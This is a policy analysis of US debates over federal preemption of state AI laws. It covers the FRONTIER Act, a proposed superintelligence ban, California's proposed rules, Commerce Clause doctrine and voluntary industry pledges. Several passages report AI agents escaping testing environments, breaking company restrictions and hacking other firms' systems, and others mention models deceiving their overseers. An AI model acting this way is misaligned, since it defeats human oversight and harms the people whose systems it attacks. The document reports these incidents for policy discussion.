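- The preemption had no end date. The June draft's would have expired after three years, so on this point the July bill was worse for the states.
- Courts might apply a clause about catastrophic risk to state laws that protect patients and consumers from AI.
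- Developers would do their own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release a high-risk model.

The federal floor in Trahan's November outline would largely address the second and third complaints, that preemption lasts too long or reaches too far. It would also help with the gap in auditing, because Illinois could keep any requirement more protective than the federal one. It is less clear whether the outline would change who first decides if a risky model is safe to release.

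### Why advocates don't trust companies to set their own limits

ARI's complaint about release decisions comes from a more general argument about incentives. A developer that delays a risky model loses ground to competitors, as OpenAI described, but if it releases the model and causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people. Its executives may care a great deal about safety and still reason that holding back would only let a less careful developer take the lead.

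*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 release from Bernie Sanders's office, lists safety promises from three AI companies. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office says none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor these promises, even after all three had admitted that their models had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems.

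That charge now looks too sweeping, since OpenAI paused training that same month, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But advocates object that each company decided for itself whether and when to stop, and when to start again. Casar said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

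A company may also fail to notice a problem. According to Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Better incentives alone wouldn't fix that, but requiring outside monitoring might.

The incentives argument is a good reason for someone outside the company to set limits. It doesn't show that the government would set good ones, and critics have several reasons to doubt that it would.

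One concern is *regulatory capture*, in which companies end up shaping the decisions of the agency that is supposed to control them. Critics close to the White House suspect large developers of wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Safety researchers Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raise a different concern, arguing that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Amodei's proposals for testing and pacing could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports.

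Bullock agreed with much of Amodei's essay but said Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He pointed out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was the weak draft that leaked in October. He challenged someone to write the strong bill Amodei had described and see whether Anthropic supported it.

The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to exempt small developers and to make auditors independent of their clients. But it does little to support federal preemption of state laws, because without preemption, a company that had won over the federal regulator would still have to deal with the states.

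States can write bad rules too. At the December panel, Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He warned that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard. Bullock's criticism of the Illinois audits is about a lack of capacity. Even a well-intentioned state can be unable to run a technical program for companies based elsewhere. These problems are reasons to have a competent federal regulator, but they don't show that states should lose their power before one exists.

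The concern that the government could abuse its powers is harder to answer. Bullock took no firm view on whether the government was right to use export controls against Anthropic's Fable model in June, but he criticized it for relying on legally questionable powers and giving the company no due process. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks the executive order signed earlier that month was a mistake because it prepares the way for a licensing regime. He called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details of how its supposedly voluntary system would work.

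Bullock concludes from the Fable episode that Congress should act, since officials will otherwise keep improvising. A statute can require evidence, deadlines and a right of appeal, but it can't guarantee that officials will apply it fairly, or at all. The June draft would have given much of the work to the Commerce Department, and Bullock noted that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Advocates who want states to keep their powers worry that federal officials might neglect the law as well as that they might misuse it.

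### From auditing to a ban

Advocates who accept that somebody else should set limits still disagree about how strict they should be. The July bill's supporters mostly want independent auditing. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems. He argues that Congress shouldn't try to write perfect, permanent rules, because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which also works on auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. Like ARI, it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

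Encode, which campaigned against the 2025 moratorium, was more reserved. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. Lori Trahan's office chose all these quotations to promote the bill, so they show that it had serious supporters but not how many advocates shared their view.

Others want the government to approve a model before its developer can release it. The MONITOR Act would require this, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already works. ARI has come close to asking for it, saying Congress should seriously debate whether to leave release decisions to companies with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, worries about what happens before release. He thinks the waiting period Amodei proposed for recursive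 self-improvement is too short, and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous, then approving them one at a time won't work either. Sanders and Casar would instead prohibit a whole class of systems. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September, would do the following:

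- permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- require developers to submit plans to the department before they build an advanced system, and get its approval before they release one
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
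- direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence

How much AI the bill would ban depends on its definitions, and the sponsors have already changed one. In early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, the AI had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The later definition is considerably narrower, since a system could match people at many tasks without surpassing them in most domains.

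The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. This clause could reach much further than the main ban. Some AI company employees already warn that the newest models can trick the people overseeing them, so a strict regulator might apply it to existing models.

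*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe.

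The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) calls the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A common objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. But his bill would pause American development without waiting for an agreement.

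Steinhauser wouldn't endorse the ban. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but thought a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he and Sanders are closer on China than on what Congress should do at home.

### Labor, privacy and civil rights groups

Many of the groups that oppose preemption worry mainly about harm that AI is already doing. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US federation of unions, told a panel in April that AI contributes to unfair automated management, can undermine workers' privacy and civil rights, and is sometimes used by companies without workers' consent or compensation. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026) reports that she wants guardrails at the federal, state and local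 levels. A federal law that covered only catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths would not address these complaints.

This is why the scope of preemption matters so much to the coalition. Bullock could accept one-to-one preemption because he focuses on catastrophic risk. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said in June that the federation opposed preempting state authority over "the development and implementation of AI", according to MeriTalk. Taken literally, her statement rules out even the one-to-one preemption that Bullock could accept.

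EPIC's position is more flexible. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. He thinks a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard, and courts could settle any direct conflicts with state law under the ordinary rules. Companies would get some of the uniformity they want, but they would have to follow the strictest rules nationwide.

Some groups belong to both camps. Encode works on frontier safety, but it argued against the 2025 moratorium by citing deepfake pornography and AI-driven scams, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. These harms are easier to explain to a legislator than the theft of model weights, and people have already suffered from them. Such arguments help to stop a bill but make compromise harder, because a sponsor who satisfies the frontier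 safety groups may still face opposition from the unions.

The National Governors Association has proposed a division of labor that could help. On 22 November it asked Congress to have the federal government oversee national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia similarly told the December panel that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress, and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states.

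### What the polls show

Advocates often say the public is on their side, and they have some evidence of public support for regulation in general. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI. In the same poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and only 5% thought people who represented their interests were leading its development. Quinnipiac is an independent pollster, but Sanders is a campaigner and is paraphrasing the questions. "The use of AI" could also mean anything from chatbots in schools to the training of frontier models.

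At the April panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said that 89% of Americans felt they were sacrificing too much privacy for the convenience and profit of technology companies, 71% saw AI as a threat to jobs, and 69% saw risks to democracy and elections. These numbers are less useful because Broadband Breakfast doesn't name the pollster or give the questions. If the privacy question used Walter's wording, it invited people to agree.

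AI clearly mattered in the midterms, but it's hard to say which AI issues voters cared about. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues report a similar result from an NBC exit poll, which may be the same one. Both results combine AI with data centers, so they don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters worried about human extinction. Data centers may account for much of the total, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

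In a separate survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, 53% of Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times.

None of these figures comes from a question about whether federal law should override state law or whether Congress should ban superintelligence. Someone who told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little could support OpenAI's blueprint, Trahan's floor or the Sanders and Casar ban.

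## Should a federal law override state AI laws?

Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed four different preemption clauses, and one clause could override a state law that another would leave in place. Whether Congress should override the states therefore depends on which laws it would override, for how long, and what would replace them.

### From a moratorium to a floor

The 2025 moratorium was the broadest proposal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have let them keep laws that made AI easier to adopt. Automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants, so the moratorium went far beyond frontier models. It contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

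The June 2026 draft was much narrower. For three years, it would have barred states from having laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have regulated what happened after a company deployed a model. General laws and common-law claims, such as product liability, would have stayed in force.

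The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office named two California laws that the draft would have displaced. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The draft would have displaced only part of SB 942, replacing the watermarking duty with voluntary federal standards. The office said the draft would instead "federalize" the three state frontier laws. States would have lost their own versions, but similar duties would have applied nationwide.

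The draft's weak point was its distinction between development and deployment, which many state laws don't make. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that forced a company to retrain or redesign the model before release might not. DLA Piper's *US Federal* was more confident that chatbot laws would survive. Trahan's office also listed laws on child sexual abuse material among those the draft would preserve, whereas Bullock expected the draft to displace parts of a Texas law on the subject. Both could be right, because a general ban on such material doesn't regulate how models are developed, but a ban on developing AI to produce it does.

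Section 9 of the original FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on that line. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, states may not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety plans and test results
- outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks
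- reports to governments about safety and security incidents

States would keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI, and control over what their own governments buy.

Section 9 has no expiry date, so it would bind the states until Congress repealed it. The bill does set time limits on many other measures, including the emergency orders that restrict a dangerous model. The two bills are easy to confuse. In Keith's account of the December panel, Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the FRONTIER Act, saying that three years is a lifetime in AI. That limit comes from the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no such limit.

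The bill also doesn't define "new", and its effect on SB 53 could depend on what the word means. If it means obligations that states create after the federal law passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, the bill would override most of SB 53. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports the second reading. So does the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which says that the clause is aimed at all three state frontier laws. But the summary isn't part of the statute, and a company and a state could each make a reasonable argument in court.

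Another problem is that the part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum size of model or amount of harm, while the other two areas concern catastrophic risks. Section 9 might therefore forbid a state from requiring the makers of medical AI to report dangerous errors, even though the federal bill requires reports only from frontier developers. A court could read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to frontier AI. Still, ARI's fear that judges would apply the bill to laws protecting patients has some basis in the text.

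Section 9 would also override state laws before some of the federal rules replacing them took effect. It has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. California could lose its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one began.

States would keep a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for federal penalties. Trahan's office said the same arrangement in the June draft would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The July bill partly undoes this protection, because once the US attorney general sues a developer over a violation, no state can start its own case about it, and the court must pause any case a state has already begun. An administration that wanted to protect a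 company could file a weak case to block or delay the states' cases.

Trahan's November outline would turn section 9 into what she calls "floor preemption". The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues say the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the exact test for "more protective" is still unknown.

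### California's next rules

California's new recommendations show what a preemption clause might have to deal with next. Newsom ordered them in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and attacked other companies' systems. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 was of limited use in these cases because developers have to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

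The state's advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment. The advisers recommended giving developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies rather than let companies choose their own. Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency.

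The most unusual proposal is a limit on computing power. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly supports the plan, each company would tell the state every quarter how it divided its computing power, including the share it gave to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. Legislators would have to define "AI research" carefully, or companies could relabel the work and avoid the cap.

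The cap may not get that far. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the proposals on safety standards, verification, incident reporting and emergency shutdowns but did not mention the cap. Timing is another difficulty. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and a law it passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. If they passed it by simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

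### Four state measures under the four clauses

The table shows how each clause would apply to a safety law like SB 53, to AB 2013, to California's proposed computing cap and to a child-protection plan from Utah. According to Broadband Breakfast, Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to write a child-protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

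| State measure | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | Section 9 of the July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety law like SB 53 | Falls | Mostly falls; similar federal duties replace it | Mostly falls, unless "new" means only future duties | Parts stricter than federal law survive |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Falls | Falls | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Child-protection plan | Falls under the ten-year version | Probably survives, unless it requires changes to the model | Survives | Survives |
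| Cap on computing for automated AI research | Falls | Falls, with no federal cap to replace it | Probably survives but is hard to enforce | Probably survives |

Even on the harsher reading of section 9, SB 53's whistleblower protections would remain, because they fall outside all three areas the section covers. They protect people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). These protections would matter more than before, because the July bill has none of its own. SB 53 also directs California's technology department to recommend updates to the law each year, but the state could no longer adopt any that added to developers' duties in section 9's three areas.

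AB 2013 was named as a target for preemption in June, but by July it seemed that it would probably remain in force. This is because Section 9 covers disclosures about a model's training only when they relate to catastrophic risk, and a general summary of training data usually has little to do with that.

The child-protection plan is even better protected. Section 9 preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers about how they build or release models, but it preserves laws protecting minors without that condition. Utah could therefore probably require a developer to change how it trains a chatbot that children use, which was doubtful under the June draft. The rest of HB 286, on safety plans and incident reports, would be about as vulnerable to being overridden as SB 53.

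Section 9 doesn't expressly forbid the computing cap, a state power to shut down a dangerous model, or minimum safety standards that a state sets itself, because none of these is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. It would thus displace the milder state rules and leave room for much more drastic ones. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since they aimed the clause at the three frontier laws that states had already passed, none of which contained a cap or a shutdown power.

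California would still struggle to enforce a cap because it would have few ways to check whether companies were complying. Its quarterly reports on computing power would probably count as disclosures about catastrophic risk, and an outside check on a company's figures would count as an audit, so section 9 would forbid the state to require either.

Developers could also argue that a state cap or shutdown order falls under conflict preemption because it obstructs the federal system of emergency orders. The bill makes those orders the "exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But that rule applies to federal officials and doesn't mention the states, so it offers only limited support for the developers' argument.

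Some legal differences between states would survive even a strict ceiling. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT's design put children and other vulnerable users in serious danger, even though OpenAI advertised it as safe. Consumer laws apply to every business, so neither the June draft nor section 9 would stop such cases. The eight courts could therefore reach different conclusions about how OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT.

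### Who decides that a law is "more protective"?

A federal floor works well when two laws differ only by a number. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline is less protective and a 48-hour deadline is more protective. But state laws also impose different kinds of requirements, and then someone has to judge which ones make people safer.

It can be hard to tell whether a state law is more protective than a federal one. A state might give developers longer than the federal deadline to report incidents but make them report more types. It might also require developers to publish reports that they would give the federal government in confidence. Publication lets independent researchers check a company's account, but it might also show attackers where a model is weak. A state's computing cap seems more protective than a federal rule that only requires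 disclosure, but a developer could reply that the cap also slows safety research.

Illinois's audit rule covers some developers that spend too little on AI to count as "large" under the July bill, but Bullock thinks the auditors will be lax because companies choose and pay them. The July bill would require the very largest developers to use federally licensed verifiers. The Illinois law covers more companies but may examine them less thoroughly, so it's hard to say which is more protective overall.

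The answer could depend on whether a judge compares whole laws or single provisions. If the judge compares whole laws, a state with one very strict rule might also keep several weak ones. If the judge compares provisions, a developer has to follow the strictest version of each and could end up with a combination of duties that no legislature chose.

Somebody then has to make the comparison. Courts could do it, but only after someone sued, and developers might wait years to learn which laws applied to them. The Commerce Department could decide faster, but states would have little reason to trust it because it belongs to an administration that has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress could list the surviving laws by name, but the list would not cover a law that California passed the following year.

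Trahan's office cited the Clean Air Act as a model for sharing enforcement with the states, but disputes over state authority have continued under that law despite its clear procedure. California may set its own vehicle emission standards if it determines that they are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones and the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. President Trump's first administration withdrew part of one waiver in 2019, and President Biden's restored it in 2022. An AI developer planning several years ahead could reasonably worry about similar reversals.

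Federal rules on medical privacy are a more encouraging precedent. They preserve state laws that are "more stringent" and list criteria for deciding which ones are. A revised FRONTIER Act could likewise count a state law as more protective if, for example, it set a shorter deadline or covered more incidents. Such criteria would settle many of the simple comparisons, but not whether publishing a report is safer than keeping it secret.

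### Does a floor keep the patchwork?

Industry objects to a floor because developers would still have to follow different rules in different states, in addition to a federal law. Schruers of CCIA told the December panel that the goal is "a harmonized national approach", not preemption "for its own sake". He worries, for example, that states will adopt different definitions of an AI product, which a floor wouldn't prevent.

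Butler of EPIC argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to conflict preemption. Conflict preemption resolves cases where one law requires what another forbids. If a state required a developer to publish details of a biological weapons test and federal law required the developer to keep them secret, the federal law would override the state's even without a clause saying so.

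But such clashes are rare. If California adopted its proposed 48-hour deadline, a developer could comply with both laws by reporting an incident to the state within 48 hours and to the federal government within 72, so there would be no conflict for a court to resolve. Industry mostly complains about the accumulation of overlapping requirements like these, which conflict preemption does little to reduce.

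Butler also makes the more useful point that most states would have little to add if Congress adopted the strictest existing rules. Trahan's outline would also override weaker state laws, so developers could follow the federal rule in most of the country and check for stricter rules in a few states. The rules would be less uniform than under a federal ceiling, but much more uniform than if all fifty states set their own.

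Under a federal floor, uniform rules would last only until a state went further, which California is already preparing to do. Industry would see this as a new patchwork, but advocates would see it as the reason for having a floor, since the federal rules that companies now find acceptable largely copy what states tried first. If California's next law turned out badly, though, the whole country might have to live with it until the state's legislature amended or repealed it, because the largest developers are based there.

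### What the president can do without Congress

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, put pressure on states over their AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Those states lose the money left over from the BEAD program after they have built the internet networks it pays for.

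Neither measure cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. A state that loses broadband money keeps its AI law and could sue, arguing that Congress provided the money without such a condition. Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order partly reflects this limit, since it directed the White House science office to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

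In its March 2026 framework, which has no legal force, the White House asked Congress for light national rules. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Schruers welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

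The FTC's wording is close to the ordinary rule on conflict preemption, so the dispute is over whether a conflict exists. A policy statement can't settle that, because courts decide for themselves what a statute preempts. The preemption argument also looks weaker against SB 53 than against Colorado's law, which was about discrimination by automated systems. No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

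Courts might have tested some of these ideas in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. But Colorado replaced the law with the weaker version before any court ruled. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

The administration can't preempt state laws by itself, but it can make legislators more reluctant to pass or keep them. Utah's HB 286 died in the state Senate after the White House called it "an unfixable bill". The effect may not last. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the legislation in the coming session.

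### The interstate commerce argument

Congress would preempt state AI laws under its constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states, which is why the FRONTIER Act's definitions refer repeatedly to "interstate or foreign commerce." Opponents of state laws sometimes argue that the Commerce Clause, which grants this power, already forbids states to regulate AI companies that operate nationwide, even if Congress does nothing. Lawyers call this implied limit on the states the *dormant Commerce Clause*.

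The limit exists, but it is too narrow to support the argument. A state generally can't favor its own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

The Supreme Court examined both limits in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small enclosures, no matter which state the farm was in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all the pork they eat comes from other states. Two farm groups argued that California was in effect dictating how farmers in places like Iowa build their barns.

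All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling business in other states. Many ordinary state laws change what companies do in other states. The farm groups had not claimed that California was favoring its own farmers, and without that claim they couldn't win on this point.

The justices divided over whether the burden was excessive. The farm groups lost 5 to 4, but the five didn't agree on why. Some thought judges had no way to weigh the cost to farmers against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Others thought the groups hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Four justices would have let the case continue. A majority of the Court left the *Pike* test in place.

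This makes a Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53 look weak. The law treats California and out-of-state developers the same, and its main duties are to publish documents and report incidents. Those duties cost far less than rebuilding barns, and California hopes they will lower the risk of mass deaths. The complaint that the strictest state ends up setting everyone's rules is much like the one the farm groups made in *Ross*, and after that decision companies would do better to take it to Congress than to the courts.

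The computing cap would be easier to challenge in court. The pork law in *Ross* applied to meat sold in California, so a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. A cap on automated research would apply to work inside a company, possibly on computers in another state, that might never lead to a product Californians use. *Ross* did not give states a general power to control activity unconnected to them. A company with researchers in San Francisco has an obvious connection to California, but a company that only sells a chatbot in the state has a weaker connection. The burden could also be much heavier than SB 53's, since a cap is meant to slow research.

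Wiblin expects companies to argue that California is reaching beyond its borders. He also expects them to raise free speech claims and to object that the shutdown power denies them due process. *Ross* doesn't help California with the last two arguments, because they rest on other parts of the Constitution.

Congress could remove much of the doubt about whether state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much, though it expects Congress to say so clearly. A federal floor that expressly authorized stricter state rules, including rules on research done elsewhere, could make California's cap easier to defend in court than it would be with no federal law.

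## How does a standard differ from a statute, and why does the choice matter?

Lawmakers who agree on what AI developers should do still have to decide what kind of document to put those rules in. For example, Illinois will be able to fine large developers that skip their yearly outside audit. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that also calls for outside auditors, but nobody can fine them for ignoring it.

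### Five kinds of document

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company, sometimes with the government | Companies that sign, as a matter of reputation | Bad publicity, and possibly a case for deceiving the public | The company can rewrite or drop it at any time |
| Voluntary technical standard | A private standards body, usually with many industry experts | Nobody, unless a law, regulation or contract requires it | Loss of a certificate, if there is one | The body's members agree on a new edition |
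| Agency guidance | A government agency such as CAISI | Nobody directly | No penalty, though the agency may look more closely | The agency rewrites it, usually without asking for public comments |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Everyone the statute lets the agency cover | Fines and court orders | The agency proposes new text, takes comments and gives its reasons |
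| Statute | Congress and the president | Everyone it covers | Whatever it provides, such as fines or prison | Congress passes another statute |

Regulations can take years to finish. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 of them and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Voluntary standards aren't necessarily quicker, because standards bodies work by consensus and their members often compete with one another.

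A binding document can also require little. xAI complied with SB 53, a statute, by publishing the framework that Bullock called barebones. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no regulatory authority. Five leading developers have still agreed to let it test their models, perhaps partly because they hope to avoid something stricter.

### "Morally binding" promises

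In July 2023, seven companies made the first White House pledge on AI, promising the Biden administration that they would, among other things, test their models for biological and cyber risks. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, there are still no such federal regulations.

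The Trump administration's version is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord is one page long, and Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* lists its four layers of control:

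- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- outside auditors or evaluators
- an independent board committee that reviews the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord contains no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the text describes what companies "should" do and adds that "it may make sense to codify" the recommendations later.

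The White House task force set a deadline of 31 December for developers to hire auditors, which makes their promise look more like an order. The accord still has no penalty for a developer that misses the date. But the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, so a developer might reasonably meet the deadline in case the accord is not voluntary in practice.

Sen. Schiff said in October that he didn't find the "self-policing moral authority argument" sufficient. According to MeriTalk, his reason was the competitive pressure that OpenAI also cites. The companies' record on earlier pledges gives his view some support. In 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed safety commitments in Seoul. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B-minus for keeping them and the other leading developers a C or worse.

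The Seoul commitments did have some use. One of their main promises was that each company would publish a safety framework, and California, New York and Illinois have since made that a legal duty. Legislators found it easier to require something that companies had already said they would do.

Pledges can occasionally have legal consequences. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers, and it has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. A developer that advertised a safety commitment and then secretly ignored it might face a similar case. Announcing a change of policy first would greatly reduce the developer's legal risk, even if it did nothing to protect the public.

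### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

An agency can make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, without reprinting it. Companies must then follow the standard as if the agency had written it. Lawyers call this *incorporation by reference*. Since 1995, Congress has told federal agencies to use private bodies' standards where practical instead of writing their own.

An agency that uses a private standard in a regulation normally has to name a particular edition. If the standards body later improves the standard, companies must still follow the old edition until the agency updates its regulation. Congress avoided this problem for toys in 2008, when it made a safety standard from the private body ASTM mandatory and let ASTM's revisions take effect after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that they don't improve safety.

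An AI law could do the same for a testing standard and give a federal agency a veto over each new edition. This would be faster than writing a new regulation every time. But the companies that could afford to send the most experts to committee meetings would have a large say in their own legal duties.

A *safe harbor* encourages companies to follow a standard by giving legal protection to those that do. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. One of these frameworks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI.

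The original FRONTIER Act contains an unusual safe harbor for the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess the largest developers. Victims of an AI catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for willful misconduct. Under the House text, an IVO avoids that charge if it met its obligations and followed "all applicable regulations, guidelines, or recommendations by the Under Secretary". The under secretary, a new official in the Commerce Department, could generally issue guidelines without seeking public comment. Lax guidelines could therefore help protect IVOs from lawsuits over poor assessments.

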